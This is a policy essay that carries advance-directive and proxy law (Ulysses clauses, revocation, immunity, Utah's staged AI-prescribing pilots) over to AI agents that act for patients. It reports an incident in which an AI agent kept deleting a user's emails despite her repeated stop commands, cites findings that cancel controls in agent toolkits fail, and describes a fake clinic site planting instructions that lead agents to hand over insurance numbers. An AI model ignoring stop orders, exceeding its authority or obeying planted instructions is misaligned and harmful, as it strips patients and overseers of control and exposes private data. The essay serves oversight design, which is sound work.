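In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. A patient can use a Ulysses clause similarly in psychiatric care, writing that she may not revoke all or part of her directive during a crisis that the directive describes.

The Uniform Act lets states choose whether to allow a Ulysses clause, but only in directives about mental health care. An ordinary appointment needs one witness, who can take part by video. A Ulysses clause needs a separate document and two witnesses in the same room, who must attest that, as far as they know, the patient understood the clause and chose it freely.

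These clauses grew out of the experience of people who had been treated too late. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three European countries, describes them as useful for patients whose capacity comes and goes and who can foresee refusing treatment, as in bipolar disorder. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, according to an interview study with the same main title by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023). According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a member of the treatment team signs the directive with the patient, so at least one clinician knows the plan.

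The main worry, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, is how to be sure that a patient's capacity is really impaired when clinicians step in early. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* adds that such contracts usually take effect when the patient is most likely still competent. The Uniform Act reduces this problem because, although its clause keeps the directive valid, the drafters expect clinicians to carry it out only after a finding that the patient lacks capacity.

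Could someone use such a clause to bind himself to an AI agent? Consider a man with bipolar disorder who cancels his psychiatric appointments and deletes every health app on his phone whenever he becomes manic. While well, he tells his AI agent to keep his appointments and alert his sister, even if he later tells it not to. He has good reason to rely on the agent, because it can respond at three in the morning, when people with mania are often awake and his sister is asleep.

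Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement* on agency law, a principal can ordinarily revoke an agent's authority even if they have agreed otherwise. A deployer that counts as the patient's agent therefore could not use its terms of service to make the patient's permission irrevocable.

That is the right result for AI agents. A patient who binds himself in advance to taking lithium knows that the drug will be the same next year, but an AI agent may by then have a different model and a different owner. One participant in the Singapore workshops that Sim and colleagues ran wanted an AI proxy to change with her as she aged, but she worried about its continual learning and still preferred the stability of a fixed legal document. A deployer would also profit from patients who could not withdraw their authority.

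The man can get most of what he wants by binding people instead of software. His mental health directive can tell his psychiatrist to disregard cancellations during mania and to call his sister. Some workshop participants wanted an AI proxy to defend their lucid wishes if relatives objected, but it can do that without having the power to refuse the patient.

A short delay would be a reasonable compromise. If the patient had asked for it in writing while well, the AI agent could wait 24 hours before cancelling a psychiatric visit and send his sister one message. Everything else the agent does for him would stop at once, and its authority would end completely by the next day.

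### Who has to know

Under the *Restatement*, a revocation ends an agent's actual authority when the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority can last longer, until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. A clinic that has taken bookings from Ruth's AI agent for a year could keep taking them in good faith after she dismisses it.

Statutes on powers of attorney contain similar protection. Utah's general statute makes a principal answerable for what an agent does in good faith without actual knowledge that the power has ended. In England, section 14 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a person who acts under a registered power that was never valid, unless they know it is invalid or know of something that would have ended a valid power. The Uniform Act lets clinicians take a directive at face value and protects those who rely on it reasonably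 and in good faith.

Such rules leave the patient unprotected until news of the revocation arrives, so the law also requires people to pass it on. Under section 17 of the Uniform Act, a surrogate like Daniel who learns that his authority has been revoked must tell a clinician responsible for the patient's care as soon as reasonably feasible. The clinician must then record the revocation.

New York has stricter rules for hospitals. Any staff member who hears of a revocation must immediately tell a physician, physician assistant or nurse practitioner. That clinician must immediately record it and notify the proxy and the medical staff responsible for the patient.

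For AI agents, most of this duty should fall on the deployer, because it has a list of every clinic and pharmacy its software has contacted for Ruth, and she probably doesn't. When she withdraws her permission, the deployer should notify all of them. Clinics should also check that a credential is still valid each time someone uses it.

### What it takes to stop an AI agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, watched an AI agent called OpenClaw delete hundreds of her emails. Her repeated attempts to stop it remotely failed, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). She had to run to the computer because, as she wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), "I couldn't stop it from my phone."

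The screenshot shows her pleading with the AI agent in the same chat where it was reporting its deletions. That is a poor stop control because it works only if the misbehaving software responds correctly. Ruth's "stop" should go to a separate control that cuts off the AI agent's access. The control should work by voice, from any telephone, and through a nurse if she doesn't have her phone with her.

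A separate control is not enough if the underlying system keeps working after the patient tells it to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source toolkits for building AI agents and found that the controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a task did not fully work in any of them.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why this is difficult. By the time a user cancels, the AI agent may have put a message in another company's queue, reserved something or passed a credential to a helper. In the paper's small scripted tests, a scheduled action still went through after a cancellation, and even after the system had withdrawn the underlying authority at its source. The action failed when the service receiving the request had also been set to refuse it. In Ruth's case, the deployer can't complete the withdrawal alone,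 because the clinic also has to reject the old credential.

Zhu and Wang's system can report that everything has stopped, that something is still running, or that the status is unknown. It never takes a missing reply as confirmation that something has stopped. Ruth's app should do the same and should not show "Agent off" while a pharmacy has yet to reply.

Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that how much a withdrawal can prevent depends on how far each action has gone. The table applies their distinctions to Ruth's errands.

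| State of the task | Effect of cancelling the credential | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| New test results, not yet read | The AI agent cannot read them. | Nothing |
| Refill request, sent but not filled | The pharmacy may still fill it. | The deployer withdraws the request, and a clinician checks whether Ruth needs the drug. |
| Booking attempt that lost its connection | The AI agent cannot try again, but the first attempt may have worked. | The deployer asks the clinic. |
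| Confirmed visit | The visit stays on the calendar. | Ruth decides whether to keep it. |
| Records copied to the deployer | The copy remains. | The deployer stops using it and deletes it if Ruth agrees. |
| Records sent to another office | Nobody can recall them. | The deployer tells Ruth who has them. |

A New York rule could serve as a model for unfinished requests. When a patient or surrogate withdraws consent to stopping life support, the attending practitioner must record this, cancel the orders to stop it and tell the staff, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2994-J*. A deployer could follow the same three steps for a records transfer. It should not follow them automatically for visits, because cancelling Ruth's cardiology visit would take care away from her, whereas the orders cancelled under the New York rule are ones that would have ended treatment.

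The deployer should keep a log of what the AI agent did, even after it deletes the medical records it copied. Ruth may later have to prove that the agent, and not she, asked for a drug.

Withdrawal is also more complicated when an AI agent passes part of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. If the deployer is Ruth's agent at common law, it is responsible to her for any company it brings in. She should therefore need to say "stop" only once, and the deployer should pass that instruction on to the sub-agents.

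But the helper may have other permission to continue. Suppose Ruth's AI agent and her cardiologist's office have each asked the same records service to collect her old scans, and Ruth then withdraws her agent's authority. If the service stopped all the work, it would interrupt the cardiologist's request, which Ruth approved separately. If it ignored the withdrawal, her agent's request would continue under the cardiologist's name. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to withdraw one permission while preserving work that someone else has independently authorized. Zhu and Wang add that the service must explicitly move any continuing work onto the other permission.

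*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) turns all this into a procedure. The system stops new work, cancels or contains work already under way, and withdraws outside credentials where it can. It records how long the stop took, what had already happened and what it could not reach. If stopping takes longer than a declared limit, a human takes over. That limit would be useful in health care because a patient or regulator could measure stopping times against it.

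An expiry date on the credential also ends authority that a patient never thinks to withdraw. Under Utah's general statute, a power of attorney does not lose force with age. That rule suits a form that may go unused for twenty years, but it would be less suitable for an AI agent that acts every week, often for someone who has forgotten signing up.

### From 9:00 to 9:20

Ruth is in the hospital with swollen legs and is thinking clearly. Last night she let her AI agent request a cardiac catheterization, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart to measure its pressures. A separate heart clinic will perform it.

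- **9:00.** Ruth tells a nurse, "Stop using that thing."
- **9:05.** The nurse types this into the chart and goes to the next patient.
- **9:20.** The heart clinic offers Thursday, and the AI agent confirms.
- **9:50.** A physician reads the note and calls the deployer.

If Ruth had been dismissing Daniel, clear words to the nurse at 9:00 would have ended his appointment. But under ordinary agency law, the deployer probably still had actual authority at 9:20, because it had no notice until 9:50. The heart clinic also had no reason to doubt the confirmation, so the booking probably stands. If the clinic belonged to the same hospital as the nurse, Ruth could argue that the hospital already knew she had withdrawn authority.

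The doctor will still need Ruth's consent on Thursday, because the booking does not count as consent. But a confirmed procedure can affect her before then. The clinic may tell her to stop taking a blood thinner, or charge her for cancelling late.

In a better procedure, the nurse would first ask Ruth whether "that thing" means the booking app, because she might mean the blood-pressure cuff. Ruth says she means the app. At 9:02 the nurse presses a button in the chart that suspends the AI agent's credential and alerts the deployer. At 9:20 the heart clinic's computer checks the credential, rejects the confirmation and holds Thursday's place until noon. At 9:30 the physician asks Ruth whether she still wants the procedure. She says she does and was only tired of the notifications, so she keeps her Thursday place while the AI agent stays suspended.

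If Ruth were confused, the first steps would be the same. The 9:30 question would go to Daniel, provided a finding of incapacity had given him the power to answer it.

Passing on a patient's wishes is already part of nurses' work, though they may not welcome another button. Section 7 of the Uniform Act requires a health-care professional who receives a health-care instruction to record it or send it to someone who will, and Ruth's words might count as an instruction. New York's rule for proxies, which requires news of a revocation to be passed on immediately, would be a clearer model. Any loss after 9:02 should fall on whoever had notice and failed to act, not on Ruth.

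### Automatic endings modeled on divorce

The divorce rule is based on the assumption that some events change a relationship so much that most patients would no longer want the other person to decide. The *Restatement*'s broader rule on changed circumstances would leave the deployer to judge whether Ruth would still agree. A company is badly placed to judge that about its own business, so specific triggers would work better.

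A change in the deployer's ownership is the closest parallel to divorce. If an insurer buys Ruth's deployer, the company that reads her records and books her visits will have new reasons to keep her away from expensive clinics. The Uniform Act's divorce rule takes effect when someone files, before the marriage ends. A deployer should likewise tell patients about a sale when it announces the sale, before the buyer takes control.

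New terms should trigger a fresh decision if they change who pays the deployer or what it may do with medical data. A new underlying model is harder to judge. Models given the same medical case have differed in how much treatment they recommend, so a switch could change the advice Ruth gets even though the agent looks the same to her. Smaller technical changes can matter too. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while keeping its old name, and they conclude that the system must reassess whether the user's permission still covers the tool.

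The list should also include the deployer's financial collapse. In England, a proxy who goes bankrupt keeps their power over health and welfare, presumably because a son with debts can still judge his mother's wishes well. A deployer's bankruptcy is different because the company may have little to sell except its customers and their data.

The serious objection is that frequent lapses would hurt the patients who depend most on AI agents, because patients who are ill, blind or alone are also the most likely to miss a notice. Suppose a deployer with 10,000 older patients changes its model every quarter, and 5 percent of the patients miss each notice. If every change ended the permission, the 500 patients who missed the notice would lose their AI agent each time, and some would find out only when they ran out of medicine.

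The effect on the patient's permission should therefore depend on what changed. The deployer could make a routine model update after testing the new model on the tasks it will perform for patients, then tell them plainly about the change. If the tests show that the new model handles refills or ranks clinics differently, the AI agent should ask for permission again before doing those things. New terms on payment or data should not apply until the patient accepts them, and meanwhile the AI agent could keep confirming visits under the old terms. After a sale, permission for tasks already under way could continue for 30 days, but the new owner should get no access to the patient's records unless she agrees.

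Before any permission runs out, the deployer should try another way of reaching Ruth, such as a phone call or a message to Daniel, and give her a list of the refills and visits that someone will have to handle. She should also be able to choose fewer interruptions, much as a wife can write that her husband will remain her proxy after a divorce. But she has to make that choice separately from accepting the sign-up terms, because otherwise the deployer could use those terms to exempt itself from every trigger on the first day.

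## Who checks proxies, and who would check AI agents

Revocation protects Ruth only if she notices that something is wrong. When she is too ill to notice, other people have to check on whoever acts for her. The Uniform Act relies first on the clinicians at her bedside to check on Daniel, and reserves judges and damages for disputes that the clinicians can't settle.

### At the bedside

The first check on Daniel is the clinician's duty to tell Ruth his decision, if possible, before carrying it out. Suppose she has pneumonia again and he agrees to a feeding tube. If she shakes her head when the nurse explains this, the nurse can tell Daniel, who may not know how she feels about it, before anyone places the tube.

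Under section 12, a clinician can also pass over a default surrogate who is unable, unwilling or too slow to carry out the duties. The Uniform Law Commission suggests that the clinician consider consulting the hospital's ethics committee, if the hospital has one.

Section 12 doesn't mention patient-appointed proxies who neglect their duties, but the Act counts a proxy as "reasonably available" only if they are willing and able to act in time. If Daniel ignored the hospital's calls for two days, the clinician could treat him as unavailable and look for someone else, though he would still be Ruth's proxy when he called back. Clinicians also don't have to obey a decision that conflicts with a surrogate's duties or exceeds their powers. If Ruth had written that she refused dialysis and Daniel demanded it anyway, the hospital would not have to give it to her.

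States differ in how hard they expect clinicians to look for the right surrogate. *Locating and Identifying Third-Party Decision-Makers* (2022) compared the statutes and found that seven states expect something like a diligent search, most expect less, and five don't appear to address the matter. The article attributes most of this variation to oversights by legislators. It recommends checking a surrogate's identity more carefully when the stakes are high, there is time, and something seems wrong. In one of its composite cases, a son wants to take his father home against medical advice, and the father, who has dementia, says he doesn't know anyone in the room. Nothing is urgent, so the hospital can ask the son for identification.

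Clinicians can't check an AI agent this way. A nurse who talks to Daniel can hear that he is unsure or hasn't understood, but a refill request from software reads the same whether or not it is a mistake. Staff could still easily tell the patient what the agent did, as they can with a human proxy. When Ruth next comes in, the receptionist could take half a minute to mention that her AI agent moved her to the afternoon clinic and sent her records to another office, and ask whether she wanted that. Ruth would then have a source of information other than the deployer, whose confirmations may repeat the agent's mistake.

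### Courts and damages

If clinicians can't resolve a problem, section 26 allows Ruth, her surrogate, her health-care providers or anyone with a recognized interest in her welfare to go to court. The judge can block a single decision that breaches Daniel's duties. The judge can also bar him from deciding at all if he is unwilling or unable to meet those duties or is a danger to Ruth, and can order a hospital to carry out a valid decision it has resisted. Arguing for less treatment is not in itself evidence that a surrogate is dangerous. Without that rule, a judge could remove a son for refusing a ventilator when his mother had asked him to refuse it.

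Section 26 does not cover guardians, because the drafters left challenges to guardians' decisions to each state's guardianship law. But under section 22, a guardian may override Ruth's written directive only if the court expressly orders it, and Daniel's decisions prevail over a guardian's unless a court orders otherwise. It is hard to say how well American courts supervise guardians. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that courts had too little data to determine the extent of abuse by guardians.

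Nobody could use Section 26 to stop Ruth's AI agent, because orders under it restrain proxies and default surrogates, who are human. But the agent's deployer might be able to use it against her son, Daniel, because any "person" with an ongoing professional relationship with the patient may petition, and "person" includes businesses. The deployer might help Ruth by showing a judge that Daniel was ignoring wishes she had recorded. It might also want to stop him from acting for her because he planned to cancel her subscription. A deployer with a real concern should normally take it to Ruth's clinician first.

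Under section 26, a court can't award money. Damages come from section 24, which covers deliberate wrongdoing:

- Anyone who forges a directive, hides or deletes one to frustrate the patient's intent, or pressures or tricks a patient into signing or revoking one owes at least $25,000.
- A clinician or hospital that intentionally violates section 21, for instance by ignoring the patient's instructions without a lawful reason, owes at least $50,000.

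States can change these amounts, and a patient who proves a larger loss can recover that instead. The drafters chose fixed minimums because patients can often prove only a small loss, and damages limited to that loss would give people little reason to comply.

The rule about forging and hiding directives applies to companies too, so it would cover a deployer that deliberately had its software suppress Ruth's change of proxy. It would not cover a software fault that lost the form, so she would have to show negligence under the state's ordinary law and prove the harm it caused her. Most errors by AI agents will probably be faults like this one. If a fault deprives 5,000 patients of something worth $100 each, few of them will hire a lawyer, so a smaller fixed sum for careless errors would make sense for the same reason the drafters gave.

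### England's Public Guardian

England's Public Guardian registers lasting powers of attorney and looks into complaints. The Guardian's office can investigate the people who hold these powers, as well as court-appointed deputies, and can ask the Court of Protection to remove them. The office's figures cover powers over money as well as health, so they are only a rough guide to how proxies treat patients.

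The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records 13,183 concerns in the year to March 2026, 17 percent more than the year before. The office accepted 3,645 for investigation and directed the rest to other services. That is about one investigation for every 2,900 registered powers of attorney, though many of the people who made them probably still have capacity. Of the investigations the office closed, 13 percent led to court action, and 82 percent needed no further action because the investigation had resolved the problem or found no evidence of one. The office filed 431 court applications arising from its investigations and supervision, and most of its litigation sought to remove someone from their role.

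In one case, a local authority reported that proxies were neglecting the care of a person without capacity and giving away the person's money. The proxies refused to produce accounts, so the office got records from the banks. It found that the person was in debt and had suffered serious injuries through neglect, and the court revoked both powers of attorney and appointed a deputy. In another case, a care home was about to evict a resident over unpaid fees, but the proxies had not taken any money. They had been overwhelmed by the choice between selling the resident's house and deferring the payments, and they settled the debt once the office helped them.

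These investigations took 198 working days on average, against a target of 70. Contested cases then took an average of another 161 working days to reach a final court order, compared with 72 when the parties agreed on the outcome in advance. The averages come from different groups of cases, but together they suggest that removing a proxy who resists can take well over a year. An AI agent taking sixty steps a month for Ruth would take about a thousand in that time. Any office that investigated AI agents would therefore need the power to suspend an agent before investigating it.

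The Public Guardian's supervision of deputies is a better model for deployers. The office generally looks into a proxy only when someone raises a concern, but deputies must file annual reports and keep records, and the office sends visitors to see some of the people in their care. It also expects more of professional deputies, who charge for their work and may act for many people at once, as Ruth's deployer does.

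When one attorney or deputy mishandles many clients' affairs, the office now usually files a few test cases and waits until the court has heard them before bringing the rest. A regulator could handle a faulty AI agent the same way, but it should suspend the faulty function for everyone before the test cases begin.

### Immunity for honest mistakes

Section 23 of the Uniform Act protects proxies and default surrogates from civil and criminal liability for health-care decisions they make while trying in good faith to meet their duties. The drafters add that the decision doesn't have to be reasonable.

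Suppose Ruth's doctors recommend a pacemaker while she lacks capacity. The operation is minor and would probably help. Daniel refuses because she told him more than once that she wanted no machines inside her. Most sons would have agreed, and a jury might think him foolish, but he is not liable if he was honestly trying to follow her wishes.

A court could still block his refusal even if he isn't to blame, because section 26 concerns whether the decision fits her wishes. His immunity covers only health-care decisions, so it would not help him if he sold her medical records. Clinicians get narrower protection: a clinician who follows a surrogate's decision is immune only if they act in good faith and reasonably believe that the surrogate has authority, and the immunity doesn't extend to treating the patient badly.

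The drafters wanted surrogates to carry out a patient's wishes with confidence, even when other people find those wishes strange. The rule also suits unpaid relatives, who make up most surrogates. If they risked a lawsuit, some would refuse to serve and others would accept every treatment to be safe.

Deployers don't get this protection, because section 23 gives a surrogate's immunity only to individuals. A legislature could extend the immunity to deployers. One argument for doing so is that a deployer worried about lawsuits might make its AI agent question every unusual request, or turn away customers as ill as Ruth, who have the most use for an agent.

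But good faith is a poor test for a company, because the people who run a deployer may sincerely want to help patients and still release barely tested software. The law tolerates honest carelessness in Daniel because the alternative may be a stranger, and because his carelessness harms one patient. A deployer earns money from its service, can buy insurance, and can repair a fault for all its users at once. If it doesn't have to pay for careless errors, it has less reason to look for them.

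One part of the immunity is worth keeping. If Ruth, while she has capacity, tells her AI agent to cancel an operation and confirms the instruction after it explains the consequences, the deployer should not be liable just because her family thinks she chose badly. This protects her right to make unusual choices, as the drafters intended. The immunity should not apply if the AI agent misheard her, went beyond what she had authorized or left out something she needed to know.

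Utah has taken the opposite approach with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its user terms to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also required Nolla to submit those terms to the state before launch. A similar rule for AI agents that act for patients would stop Ruth's deployer from using its terms to escape liability.

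### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Suppose 20,000 patients each rely on a relative to set out their pills, and 1 percent of the relatives make a serious mistake. About 200 patients then get the wrong pills or the wrong dose. One daughter confuses two bottles in March, and a husband doubles a dose in June. Pharmacists and nurses catch some of these mistakes, but nobody looks at them together, and most leave no record.

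Now suppose that the same patients use one AI agent to turn prescription labels into reminders. Its only mistake is to list methotrexate, an arthritis drug taken once a week, as once a day. Taking it daily can kill. If 200 of the patients take methotrexate, the error rate is again 1 percent, but all 200 get the same dangerous reminder on the same morning.

The deployer can also find all 200 patients within an hour of the first report by searching its logs for the drug's name, then correct the reminders and telephone every patient. No one could trace and correct the relatives' mistakes this way. An AI agent's fault is therefore more dangerous until someone notices it, but easier to correct afterwards, so early detection is far more valuable than it is with human helpers.

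Logs help only if someone outside the deployer can use them, because a company that discovers its own fault may be tempted to fix it quietly. A log of actions may also not show why the AI agent acted, and the agent's explanation may be wrong. Because the logs contain patients' medical details, an inspector should see only the identifying information the inspection requires.

The error rate of AI agents in routine care is still uncertain. Ardic (2026) reviewed the research on clinical AI agents in November and found promising uses in automating workflows and communicating with patients. But most of the evidence came from technical validation, early prototypes and conceptual work, and relatively few studies followed the systems prospectively in ordinary practice. A high score in a simulated clinic is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent will handle Ruth's referrals well, because real clinics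 change their forms, lose messages and disagree about her medicines.

A test should also cover more than whether an AI agent completes tasks correctly. An agent may go beyond its instructions or ignore them, like the one that kept deleting Summer Yue's emails while she told it to stop. It may also act on false information it reads online. For example, a fake clinic website could tell AI agents that they must enter an insurance number to hold an appointment. An agent that fills in every genuine form perfectly might be especially likely to comply.

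Each of these failures needs its own test. To check whether the AI agent follows instructions, testers could give it a task that it can finish only by exceeding its permission, and see whether it stops and asks. To check whether misleading content affects it, they could plant false instructions on a website and see what data left the system. In both tests, they should score the agent's actions, not its own report of them.

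### Staged supervision in Utah

Utah's agreement with Nolla is an example of checking an AI system closely at first and less closely as evidence builds up. The AI acts as a prescriber, so it judges what treatment a patient should have, whereas a proxy judges what the patient would accept. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults can use it to get creams and other topical acne treatments without an office visit, and the AI can choose only from preapproved options.

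A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a somewhat different schedule. Two physicians approve each early prescription, and later reviews are weekly and then monthly, with a sample of at least 10 percent.

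However long it has run, a pilot can leave the first stage only if the AI agrees with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and never misses a "hard stop", a rule that requires the AI to block a case or pass it to a person. Pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18 trigger hard stops. The company must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

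A hundred patients are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. An AI that made a serious error in 3 percent of cases would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 cases without one. But a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the first 100 cases, and about a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the next 500. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but much less so for a drug like methotrexate.

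Checking a sample of cases afterward works well for errors that AI systems repeat. A random 10 percent sample has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one affected patient if a fault affects 30 patients, but only a 10 percent chance if it affects one. Utah therefore also requires a review of every reported adverse event.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how such a schedule can go wrong. In the pilot, Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the company planned for physicians to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging officials to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory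 Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

The early results were fairly reassuring. In a presentation to the board, the State of Utah reported that clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious. Agreement between clinicians is the right comparison, because no AI can agree with both physicians when they disagree with each other. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the physicians who reviewed the first five months' cases were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review.

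The state also corrected a weakness in the schedule. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions of any kind, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A good record with blood-pressure pills is weak evidence that Doctronic can handle antidepressants, just as a thousand correct bookings would be weak evidence that an AI agent can handle refills.

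### A schedule for patient-side AI agents

Utah could not simply apply this program to Ruth's deployer. Companies accept the state's supervision because, in return, it relaxes a rule that blocks them. Prescribing without a physician breaks such a rule, but booking a visit for a customer generally doesn't, so a deployer has nothing to gain by applying. Supervision would have to come from a statute, or from clinics and booking networks that require it before they let an AI agent connect. States also can't waive federal law. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. An AI agent that came close to giving treatment advice would raise the same question.

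The table adapts Utah's stages to refill requests. The right-hand column is a proposal.

| | Nolla's AI prescriber | A patient-side AI agent requesting refills |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves each prescription. | A pharmacist who doesn't work for the deployer approves each request. |
| Next 500 patients | A physician reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them. | The pharmacist reviews requests daily, and patients say whether they wanted them. |
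| Afterwards | A physician reviews a weekly sample. | The pharmacist reviews a weekly sample, every complaint and every request a clinic rejected. |
| What counts as an error | A physician would have decided differently. | The patient didn't authorize the request, the medicine list was out of date, or the agent reported something false. |
| Return to full review | After a severe adverse event | After a severe adverse event, or after an update that changes how the agent handles refills |

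The main difference is what counts as an error. A second physician can judge a prescription, but only Ruth can say whether she wanted her refill sent to a different pharmacy. Patients would therefore have to do some of the checking, and many would tap "yes" without reading. The reviewers could phone a few patients each week and ask what they had wanted before telling them what the AI agent did.

The hard stops would also differ, and would include signing a waiver, sending records to a new recipient, and acting after the patient had said stop. A single missed hard stop should keep the AI agent from advancing to the next stage, however well it does otherwise. The schedule should also record how long the agent takes to stop and how often it should have asked Ruth something but didn't. Bookings could move through the stages faster than refills, because a wrong booking is usually easy to reverse.

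This approach would not work for an AI proxy that decided about life support, even if a legislature allowed one. Reviewers would need to know whether its decisions matched what patients wanted, but they could ask only patients who survived and regained capacity. Those patients might complain about treatment they would have refused, but nobody who died because the software wrongly refused treatment could report the mistake. An AI proxy that refused treatment too readily could therefore build up an excellent record, so a regulator would have to keep a person reviewing every refusal before it took effect, however many patients the software had already served.
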